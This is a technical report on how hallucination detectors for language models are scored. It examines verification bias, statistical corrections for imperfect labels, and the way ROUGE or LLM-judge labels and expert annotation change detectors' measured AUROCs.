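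The 11 annotators were graduate students and machine-learning engineers. Most were experts in hallucination detection, but not necessarily in the passages' subjects. Bao and colleagues dropped sports passages with terminology that the annotators did not know. At least two people labelled each summary, first independently and then after discussing their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha was as low as 0 in some of the first-round work. It was reported as 0.75 for the two clearest categories, "consistent" and "unwanted".

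To score the detectors, Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if its worst span was "unwanted" or "questionable". They counted "benign" additions, which common knowledge supports, as sound. About two-thirds of the summaries were hallucinated by this rule. They measured balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for random guessing. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, scored 62%. GPT-4o as a simple judge scored 52% or 56%, depending on the prompt, and True-NLI scored 51%.

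The selection alone could produce scores close to these. Suppose two detectors each classify 90% of hallucinated outputs and 90% of sound ones correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 18% of outputs, and exactly one of them is right each time. If experts label only these disagreements, both detectors score 50%. A third detector that is equally accurate and independent of the other two would score 90% on the same outputs, because its mistakes did not affect which outputs were selected.

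FaithBench ranks four of the five detectors used to select its summaries, which probably puts those four at a disadvantage. The selection also favours cases that at least one detector got right, so errors that all five missed are underrepresented. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging samples. FaithBench is useful for finding where detectors fail, but its scores do not estimate their accuracy on ordinary summaries. The same caution applies to the study by Janiak and colleagues, covered in the next section, which selected cases where automatic labels conflicted.

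### When experts check only the flags

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive examination. In medicine, patients with a positive scan are more likely to have a biopsy, so doctors learn little about the disease in those with a negative scan. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

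In the running example, experts who check only the 215 flagged outputs find 80 hallucinations and 135 false flags. Their estimate of precision, 37%, is correct. But they cannot find any misses, so sensitivity appears to be 80/80, or 100%. Specificity appears to be 0%, because every sound output they read was flagged. In a check of this kind by Lin and colleagues, experts inspected 200 flagged passages from a larger set of reviews and confirmed 11. This gives a precision of 5.5% but no information about misses.

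The remedy is to have the experts label some unflagged outputs as well. Suppose they label a random 157 of the 785 unflagged outputs and find four hallucinations. Each labeled output represents five, so the detector missed an estimated 4 × 5 = 20 hallucinations, and its estimated sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20), or 80%.

Four errors are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval for 4 out of 157 runs from 0.7% to 6.4%, which means roughly 5 to 50 misses among the 785. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 62% to 94%. Even if the sample had contained no errors, there could still be about 15 misses among the 785 (the one-sided 95% limit).

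*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a similar medical example. Of 500 patients, 100 had abnormal scans and 400 had normal ones. Biopsies of 75 patients with abnormal scans found the disease in 50, and biopsies of 40 patients with normal scans found it in five. The scan's sensitivity was 91% among patients who had a biopsy, but 57% after correcting for those who did not. If the biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. With one case it would have been 87%, and with none 100%.

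AUROC estimates are just as unreliable when few diagnoses are verified. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients with 10% prevalence and a true AUROC of 0.75. Only a tenth of the patients, mostly those with high test results, had a verified diagnosis. The middle 95% of corrected AUROCs ran from 0.58 to 0.86, and only 77% of the nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. Cronin and Vickers estimated that such a study is about as precise as one with 100 patients, all with verified diagnoses.

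### Weighting the labels

Multiplying by five is an example of inverse-probability weighting, which weights each labelled output by one divided by its chance of selection. In the running example, flagged outputs get a weight of 1 and unflagged ones a weight of 5. The same weights work for AUROC if each pair is weighted by the product of its two outputs' weights.

The method requires every output to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. FaithBench does not meet this condition, since passages outside the top 115 had no chance of being chosen. Very small chances also make the estimate imprecise. If experts label one unflagged output in 100, each hallucination they find adds 100 to the estimated number of misses.

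Checking every flagged output is not the best use of labels for measuring sensitivity. It gives the exact precision on the outputs in the example, but the uncertainty about sensitivity comes mainly from the unflagged ones. The experts labelled 372 outputs in total. A simple random sample of that size would contain about 37 hallucinations, about 30 of them flagged, and would give an interval for sensitivity from about 65% to 92%, slightly narrower than the earlier one.

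### How many hallucinations are enough

In a random sample, the precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of hallucinated outputs, not the total. For a sensitivity *s* and a 95% interval of plus or minus *d*, the usual approximation is

number of hallucinated outputs = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

If sensitivity is around 80%, estimating it with an interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points requires about 62 hallucinated outputs, and an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires 246. The table shows how many outputs experts would have to label to find that many.

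| Prevalence | Plus or minus 10 points | Plus or minus 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 124 | 492 |
| 10% | 620 | 2,460 |
| 1.7%, as in HalluPeer | 3,600 | 14,300 |

Collecting 3,600 labels would take 1,500 hours at 25 minutes per claim, the time needed for Huang and colleagues' benchmark. Enriched and injected samples are appealing for this reason, but they save labeling time only if their errors are about as hard to detect as natural ones.

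Setting the threshold on separate data matters most when there are few hallucinations. If researchers lower the threshold just enough to catch all five hallucinations in a sample, sensitivity on that sample is 100%. But a new hallucination from the same source has a one-in-six chance of scoring below those five and being missed, so the expected sensitivity on new outputs is about 83%.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends a stricter test, tuning a detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another, which also shows whether it works on unfamiliar material. A hospital that will use the detector on only one type of note may learn more from a second random sample of its own notes.

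### Combining a few expert labels with many automatic ones

An LLM judge can label thousands of outputs, and a small set of expert labels can then correct its errors. One method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge flags a share *p* of outputs, the estimated prevalence is

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

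With the running example's figures, this gives (0.215 + 0.85 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.10, the true value. But the experts' labels give only estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and small errors in these estimates can change the corrected prevalence a lot when hallucinations are rare. An estimated specificity of 80% would give a corrected prevalence of 2.5%, and an estimate of 90% would give 16%.

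*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to LLM judges and gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one example, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval 0.1 wide. This example is favourable because the corrected accuracy is 0 and the interval cannot extend below 0. If the same judge called half of the answers correct, the paper's formula would give an interval about 0.21 wide.

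With the correction, the experts' sample need not have the same prevalence as the outputs under study, so it can be enriched. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both, which is doubtful if the experts labelled injected errors and the judge will face natural ones. Results for one language model also may not carry over to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, for judges of biology answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models by J, so a small J magnifies it. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

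Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over the large set and subtracts the average difference between judge and experts on the small set. In the running example, the judge flags 21.5% of outputs. If the experts label a random subset and find that the judge over-flags by 11.5 points there, the estimate is 10%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the experts' average and adds only a fraction of the information from the judge:

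estimate = expert average + λ (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The small set must be a random sample, or researchers must weight its labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table uses the paper's formulas to give standard errors, in percentage points, for two judges. It assumes 100 expert labels on randomly chosen outputs, a very large number of automatic labels and a true prevalence of 10%.

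| Method | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 85% | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| PPI | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 2.6 | 1.9 |

With the weaker judge, Rogan–Gladen and basic PPI both give less precise estimates than the 100 expert labels alone. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as about 129 expert labels alone would give, a number that *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls the effective sample size. With the stronger judge, the effective sample size rises to about 250.

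These methods for estimating how common hallucinations are can also help count a detector's misses. Researchers could run a second checker on all 785 unflagged outputs, have experts label a random 157 of them, and use PPI++ to correct the checker's count. If the checker misses the same hallucinations as the detector, the estimate is still unbiased but hardly more precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

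Some newer methods also use the judge's uncertainty to choose which outputs go to the experts, and then apply inverse-probability weights. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) points out that if a team labels in stages and stops once the result looks clear enough, an ordinary 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of labels in advance or by using a confidence sequence, a series of usually wider intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops.

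## Benchmark experiments that replace experts with automatic labels

Many published accuracy figures for hallucination detectors come from question-answering datasets with an answer key. A program compares each model answer with the key and labels it right or wrong, so researchers can label thousands of answers without an expert. A detector's AUROC therefore depends on the labelling program as well as on the detector.

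### Semantic entropy in 2024

In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). Six models from 2023 (three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct) gave one-sentence answers to 400 test questions from each dataset. The table shows average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of task and model.

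| Detector | Basis of the score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten sampled answers over different meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when the model grades its own answer beside sampled alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of the sampled answers over different wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

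Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across the three model families and all sizes. Embedding regression, a kind of probe, did worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different datasets.

To label the answers, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the expected answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the two answers meant the same thing. In the supplement, they checked several automatic labelling methods against human judgement and chose GPT-4 because it gave the best results. The article itself reports no agreement rate, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 was wrong.

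The labels count every wrong answer as an error, including misconceptions that a model repeats each time. Semantic entropy is meant to detect only confabulations, so Farquhar and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on how well it does so. They also argue that confabulations must be a major source of error, because semantic entropy outscored embedding regression, which can in principle detect other kinds of error too. The embedding regression classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset, however, which weakens this argument.

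Semantic entropy uses GPT-3.5 to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and the labels also depend on this kind of decision, made by GPT-4. If both models treat "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, a correct answer can get a high entropy score and a "wrong" label, and the benchmark counts the detector's mistake as a success. Such cases would have to be common to explain semantic entropy's lead of 0.09 over the next best method.

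### Labels from word overlap

Other studies label answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap created in 2004 to grade summaries. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the measured accuracy of detectors. It studies a version called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the expected one. ROUGE-L divides the length of this sequence by the length of each answer and takes the harmonic mean of the two results, called F1. An answer with an F1 below 0.3 counts as hallucinated.

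One of their examples is a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The expected answer is "1813", and the model gives the right year in a 12-word sentence. Only one word matches, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. When the expected answer is a single word, a correct answer of *n* words has an F1 of 2/(n + 1), so every correct answer of six or more words fails. The opposite mistake also occurs. If the expected answer is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", one of the two words matches, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer passes.

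Janiak and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues for the ROUGE threshold of 0.3. However, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to label answers for their main results, and for very short answers they used a different overlap score with a threshold of 0.5. The criticism of ROUGE therefore does not apply to Farquhar and colleagues' AUROC of 0.790.

### Two automatic labellers against three people

As an alternative to ROUGE, Janiak and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as an LLM judge. Given the question, the expected answer and the model's answer, it labeled the model's answer "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Refusals counted as hallucinations. To find out whether ROUGE or the LLM judge gave better labels, the researchers had three people independently assess 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to NQ-Open questions. The three agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.799. They were unpaid friends and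 acquaintances of the researchers, and the study reports no subject expertise, so this was not a check against expert annotation.

The published ratios fit a sample in which people judged 70 answers hallucinated and 130 correct. The counts below follow from those ratios.

| Labeller | Hallucinations found (of 70) | Correct answers flagged (of 130) | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
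| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.723 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.142 |

Both labellers found the same number of hallucinations, but ROUGE also flagged more than three-quarters of the correct answers. In their discussion of this table, Janiak and colleagues write that ROUGE has high precision but misses many hallucinations. The table shows low precision and high recall, which they describe correctly in their abstract.

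Janiak and colleagues say in an appendix that they deliberately sampled answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. But the two cannot have disagreed on all 200, because exactly one of them would then have flagged each hallucination, and their recalls would add up to 1, which they do not. The counts are consistent with between 76 and 130 disagreements, which fits the main text's description of a balanced selection. The sample still contains more disputed answers than a random sample would, so the precision figures do not estimate how accurate either labeller is on the whole dataset.

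The judge was clearly the better of the two, but 24 of its 91 "hallucinated" labels were wrong. Comparing its kappa of 0.723 with the annotators' 0.799 also understates the gap between them, because the judge was compared with the consensus of three people and the annotators with each other individually.

### How the ranking changed

Janiak and colleagues then scored the same detectors twice, once against ROUGE labels and once against the judge's labels. They used about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets for prompts without example answers. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were. Eigenscore measures how much the model's activations vary between sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the activations of a single answer occupy.

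| Score | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

For both models, the score that best detects hallucinations is the number of tokens in the answer when ROUGE supplies the labels, and semantic entropy when the judge does. The choice of labels would therefore change which detector a researcher picks.

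The 45.9% drop highlighted in Janiak and colleagues' abstract is for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. They divided the difference of 0.268 by the lower figure; dividing by the original figure gives a drop of 31%. They use the original figure as the base in another table, so eRank's average drop for Llama is 20.2% in one place and 16.7% in another. Neither calculation conveys the change well, because a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. Perplexity's margin above chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters of its apparent ability.

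Random errors in the ROUGE labels could not have produced this pattern. On NQ-Open, ROUGE labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct. If the judge was right, at least a third of the answers that ROUGE labelled hallucinated were correct. By the label-error formula given earlier, if these errors were independent of a detector's scores, even a perfect detector would score no more than 0.83. Yet perplexity scored 0.852, eRank 0.925 and answer length 0.934. These three measures must share many of their errors with ROUGE, which penalises long answers whether or not they are correct.

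Janiak and colleagues confirmed this by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. With ROUGE labels, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions.

The effect was much smaller when the prompt included five examples of short answers. For Llama, perplexity then had the same average AUROC (0.78) with either set of labels. For Mistral, which still wrote longer answers than the examples suggested, perplexity's average AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Word overlap is therefore more reasonable for labeling answers when both the model's answers and the answer key are short.

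Replacing ROUGE with another automatic similarity measure did not solve the problem. Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE, BERTScore, BLEU, SummaC and UniEval with the judge's labels. Without example answers in the prompt, ROUGE matched those labels best for both models, with AUROCs of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral, so it ranks answers reasonably well. Much of the error comes from the fixed threshold of 0.3, which is too strict for full sentences.

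The main comparison tables also make the weakest detectors look slightly better than they are. None of the 216 AUROCs in these tables is below 0.5, although several scores are close to useless and should fall below it about half the time. This would be expected if the direction of each score (whether high or low values count as suspicious) was chosen after seeing the labels. Anyone using a detector on new answers has to choose the direction in advance.

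### Answer length as a rival detector

Even with the judge's labels, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model may elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, or that an initial error may lead to others. Length is thus a real sign of error as well as a source of bias in ROUGE.

They tested three simple scores: the length of one answer in tokens, the average length of several sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those lengths. With example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the standard deviation did best for Llama, at 0.751 on average, and the average length did best for Mistral, at 0.713. Eigenscore, which analyses a network's activations, did slightly worse, at 0.747 for Llama and 0.694 for Mistral. It may largely be measuring length, since its correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

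Janiak and colleagues' results only partly support their further claim that length scores often match or exceed semantic entropy. Semantic entropy averaged 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral, higher than any length score. A length score beat it in one of the six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.007, and tied with it in another. Semantic entropy's correlation with length was also lower, at 0.44 and 0.63. It would still be sensible for every study to report the AUROC of answer length, since this takes almost no computation and shows how much a complicated detector adds.

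The paper does not report how any detector scored against the 200 human labels. That would have been the most direct test, though not a very precise one. With 70 hallucinated and 130 correct answers, an AUROC of 0.73 has a 95% interval of about ±0.08. This is narrow enough to confirm the collapse in perplexity's performance, but too wide to distinguish the performance of semantic entropy from that of answer length.

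### Probes trained and tested on labels from one system

Obeso and colleagues had no answer key for the names, dates and other entities in long answers, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label them. Against these labels, the linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also trains low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small matrices added to the network, reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the non-hallucinated entities, the LoRA probe found 72% of the hallucinated ones and semantic entropy found 39%.

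The comparison is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity, sampled ten short continuations and measured how much their meanings varied. Farquhar and colleagues had warned against a similar procedure for biographies, because a resampled sentence may move on to a different fact about the person. Starting mid-sentence leaves less room for such changes, but some of the measured variation is probably unrelated to truth.

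The probes had another advantage over semantic entropy because the same system labelled their training and test data. They could learn its labelling patterns, including its mistakes, while semantic entropy involves no training. The system could label an entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and the last two both counted as hallucinated. It was instructed to choose "insufficient information" for obscure claims that it could not confirm. A real but little-known journal article could therefore count as a hallucination, and a probe that had learned to give high scores to obscure names would get credit for detecting it.

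Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in three ways:

- A person looked up 50 randomly chosen entities without seeing the labels, and agreed with 84% of them. With so few entities, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 93%.
- They had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors. The labeller found 729 of these (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated.
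- They relabelled 224 answers with Claude Opus 4, a stronger model. The probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01.

### How high could a perfect detector score?

Obeso and colleagues say that label errors limit the performance they can measure, but they do not calculate the limit, so the estimates in this section are not theirs. The labeller missed 19.4% of the inserted errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If label errors are independent and there are equal numbers of hallucinated and sound entities, the label-error formula gives a perfect detector an AUROC of 0.82 at these rates. No other prevalence gives a noticeably higher figure. The probes' AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.90 should therefore be impossible unless one of the assumptions is wrong.

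The labeller correctly labelled every inserted error that it picked out as an entity to check. The 175 errors it missed were in text that it never picked out. Because the AUROC covers only entities that the labeller picked out, these misses do not add wrong labels to the test, but the test does not measure how well detectors catch hallucinations of this kind. The last column of the table is calculated without the misses.

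| Prevalence | Perfect detector's AUROC, with misses and false positives | With false positives only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

If the labeller's only errors are false positives, the probe can reach an AUROC of 0.90 as long as at least 40% of the labelled entities are hallucinated. If the share is lower, either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the rewritten passages, or the probe makes some of the same mistakes as the labeller.

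There are arguments for both explanations. The inserted errors were subtle, such as a changed date, so a completely invented citation may be easier to recognise. But the labeller's false positives matter more here, and they occur on true statements. Obeso and colleagues expect true statements from Wikipedia to be easier to verify than those in ordinary model answers. If so, the real false-positive rate would be higher than 15.8%.

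The relabelling with Opus 4 is some evidence against shared mistakes. If the probe had mainly learned errors peculiar to Sonnet 4, its AUROC should have fallen when Opus 4 supplied the labels, but it rose slightly. However, Opus 4 comes from the same company as Sonnet 4 and may have trouble verifying the same obscure facts.

Mathematics problems provide better evidence, because an LLM judge only had to compare the final answer with a known solution. The LoRA probe could not benefit from failed web searches on these problems, and it had never trained on such problems. Its AUROC was still 0.875 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.793 for semantic entropy, and 0.885 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.852. The probe therefore does detect errors, but its lead over semantic entropy was between 0.03 and 0.08, much less than the 0.19 on long answers. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference,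 because the tasks differ in other ways too.

The probes reached their highest AUROC, 0.98, on trivia questions with the 70B model. This test was unusually clear-cut because Obeso and colleagues had the model answer each question five times and kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time. This filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the questions the model sometimes gets right, which are probably the hardest to classify.

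### Two benchmarks from 2026

*OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets by Li and colleagues, uses GPT-4o mini as a judge to label responses. This judge receives the task, any source text, the reference answers and, where available, known wrong answers, and labels the whole response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Li and colleagues chose to label whole responses because claims and spans are hard to define consistently across summaries, code and tool calls. They present the judge as a way to get comparable labels across such different tasks. Some tasks allow more direct checks, such as running a program to see whether it works.

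Using the same judge does not make results comparable across studies. Janiak and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and semantic entropy was their best detector on Llama 3.1 8B, with an average AUROC of 0.760 on question answering. In Li and colleagues' *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy averaged 0.625 on question answering with the same model, and 12 of the 16 other scores did better. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question to Janiak and colleagues' ten, included multiple-choice questions, and excluded abstentions, which the other study counted as hallucinations.

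Another result suggests that noise from the small number of samples may have lowered semantic entropy's score. Semantic entropy probes, which use a model's activations to predict semantic entropy, scored 0.185 higher on the same questions, at 0.810. An approximation would not normally beat the original by that much. A probe can average out random variation between samples, but the gap seems too large for that alone, and differences in how Li and colleagues implemented the two methods may also have contributed.

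*OpenHalDet* also includes supervised detectors, which learn from labelled answers. Its standard procedure draws training and test data from the same labelled pool, so these detectors may learn GPT-4o mini's errors, as Obeso and colleagues' probes may have learned Claude's. The supervised detectors were among the best on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, where SAPLMA scored 0.81 and PRISM 0.82. Some of their lead over untrained methods may come from reproducing labelling errors that also appear in the test data.

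Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, take a stricter view of labels. They list seven properties that a benchmark should have:

1. Its hallucinations occur naturally and are not inserted.
2. People have verified the test labels, and the benchmark reports how many annotators there were, what expertise they had and how often they disagreed.
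3. Its tasks involve long source texts.
4. It includes training labels with realistic errors.
5. It covers both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions.
6. Its answers come from several language models.
7. It covers several subject areas.

They examined 23 existing benchmarks, and none had all seven. They describe labels from an LLM judge as practical but noisy, and accept them for training but not for testing.

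Their results support the first requirement. A supervised detector had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, where a language model produced the hallucinations on request, but only 66% to 69% on two benchmarks with natural hallucinations. They also found that label errors harm supervised detectors considerably more when they depend on the content of an answer than when they are random. An LLM judge's errors are likely to depend on content, because a judge tends to fail on particular types of answer.

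Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TRIVIA+, shows that human labels are not always reliable either. Its 18 annotators were fluent in English and had two rounds of training, but the paper mentions no subject expertise. The annotators compared answers with source texts that averaged 9,300 characters, the longest being 94,000. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, two annotators who agreed on a yes-or-no label would be right 92% of the time, and the figure should be higher with the four labels used here. The annotators therefore tended to make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues responded by collecting up to six labels per sentence, which helps less when annotators share mistakes.

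TRIVIA+ also uses ROUGE, but only to choose questions; people labelled the answers. To find more hallucinations, Chen and colleagues selected questions on which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE overlap below 0.1 with the expected answer. Janiak and colleagues showed that low overlap also selects for long answers, so the benchmark may contain more of them than ordinary use would produce.

### The case for automatic labels

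Researchers continue to use automatic labels mainly because expert labelling takes so much time. Janiak and colleagues labelled about 46,000 answers (11,600 questions, two models and two kinds of prompt). At one minute per answer, one person would need over 770 hours to label them all, and having three people label every answer would take over 2,300 hours in total. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on about 25,000 answers, most of them long texts with many entities. If an expert spent 25 minutes checking just one claim from each answer, as Huang and colleagues' specialists did, this would take more than 10,000 hours.

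Large samples also reduce random error. For an AUROC of 0.73 on the 3,610 NQ-Open questions, the 95% interval is about ±0.016, one-fifth as wide as the interval from the 200 human labels. This helps researchers compare many detectors, models and settings, or look for a sudden drop on one type of task. But the interval covers only sampling error. Changing the labels on the same questions moved perplexity's AUROC by 0.268, about 16 times the interval's margin.

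Automatic labels are most trustworthy when the correct answer is short and known, because the labeller only has to recognise paraphrases of it. They are least trustworthy when the labeller has to determine what is true without a reference answer, particularly in specialist subjects, or when the detector was trained on labels from the same system. In those cases, having experts label a few hundred randomly chosen test outputs would show how often the automatic labels are wrong and whether the detector tends to be wrong on the same outputs.

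## Studies that score detectors directly against experts

A detector's result against human labels depends on who the annotators are, what they can see and which piece of text they judge. In the 2023 and 2024 studies below, the annotators were researchers or professional annotators. In the later studies, physicians or other people with medical training supplied most of the labels.

### Labels made by hand in 2023 and 2024

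*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) reported that probes outscored a human annotator. The probes detected hallucinations from the activations of Llama 2 13B on three tasks: summarising news articles, replying in a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. The paper counted any text that the source did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true.

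Three annotators marked the smallest spans in each response that would need changing. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. Another professional annotator studied the training labels, completed a practice round with feedback, and then labelled the test set. The table compares this annotator with the best probe on whole responses. The last row is calculated from the share of hallucinated responses.

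| | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a hallucination | 28% | 70% | 54% |
| Fleiss's kappa of the three annotators | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| F1 of the best probe | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| F1 of the professional annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| F1 of the same probe trained on synthetic errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| F1 of flagging every response | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

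The kappas indicate what F1 to expect from a person. If two annotators each call a share p of the responses hallucinated, the F1 of one against the other is

F1 = p + κ(1 − p)

This gives 0.56, 0.85 and 0.79 for the three tasks, assuming that each annotator marked about as many responses as the majority did. The professional scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79, and so matched the majority about as well as the original annotators matched each other. The score on news summaries was low mainly because people disagreed so much about them.

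Like Obeso and colleagues' probes, this probe had the advantage that its training and test labels came from the same source, here the majority vote of the three annotators. When CH-Wang and colleagues trained it on deliberately altered texts instead, it scored lower than the professional on two of the three tasks, though this may also be because artificial errors are worse training material. Outscoring the professional on the annotators' labels shows that the probe is better at predicting that group's verdict than someone outside it, but does not show that it is better at detecting when a summary departs from its article. A blind panel could test that by judging the responses on which the probe and the professional disagreed.

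The probe's lead was also smaller on spans, where it scored higher than the professional on news summaries (0.55 against 0.40), the same on restaurants (0.56) and lower on conversation (0.81 against 0.84). CH-Wang and colleagues tested differences for statistical significance but gave no confidence intervals for the F1 scores.

The biography test by Farquhar and colleagues in 2024 also used hand-made labels, with the researchers themselves marking the 150 claims as true or false. They chose people who had a Wikipedia page but no extensive biography online, so the model was likely to make mistakes about them. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both an adapted version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.08, even before allowing for correlation between claims from the same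 biography.

### Semantic entropy on obstetrics questions

Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, used questions from the membership examinations of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. The questions came from a private database, so GPT-4o, the model tested, was unlikely to have seen them in training. They converted the questions from multiple choice to short answer and sampled ten answers to each from the August 2024 version of the model. They report 1,644 questions in total, but their counts of factual (1,080) and reasoning (590) questions add up to 1,670.

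GPT-4o also marked the answers. The program took the answer with the lowest perplexity from the largest group of answers with the same meaning, and GPT-4o judged whether that answer and the examination's answer entailed each other. Half of the answers were wrong by this measure. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, and perplexity had one of 0.62 (0.60 to 0.65). For semantic entropy, the abstract gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.78, but a table gives 0.73 to 0.78. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.74 to 0.78, so the table is probably right.

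One marking rule favours semantic entropy. If two groups tied for largest, the answer counted as wrong regardless of its content. Ties are most common when the answers have many different meanings, which is also when semantic entropy is high. For example, ten answers with ten different meanings would always count as a correctly detected error.

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.2, which makes answers less random, reduced semantic entropy's AUROC to 0.71, probably because the model varied its answers less even when it was wrong.

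Three specialists in obstetrics and gynaecology then assessed 105 questions, which Penny-Dimri and colleagues say they selected at random. For each question, the specialists saw the examination's answer, the model's lowest-perplexity answer and all the sampled answers in their groups. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 (0.91 to 1.00) against the specialists' judgements, and perplexity had an AUROC of 0.57 (0.45 to 0.68).

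### Why the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.97

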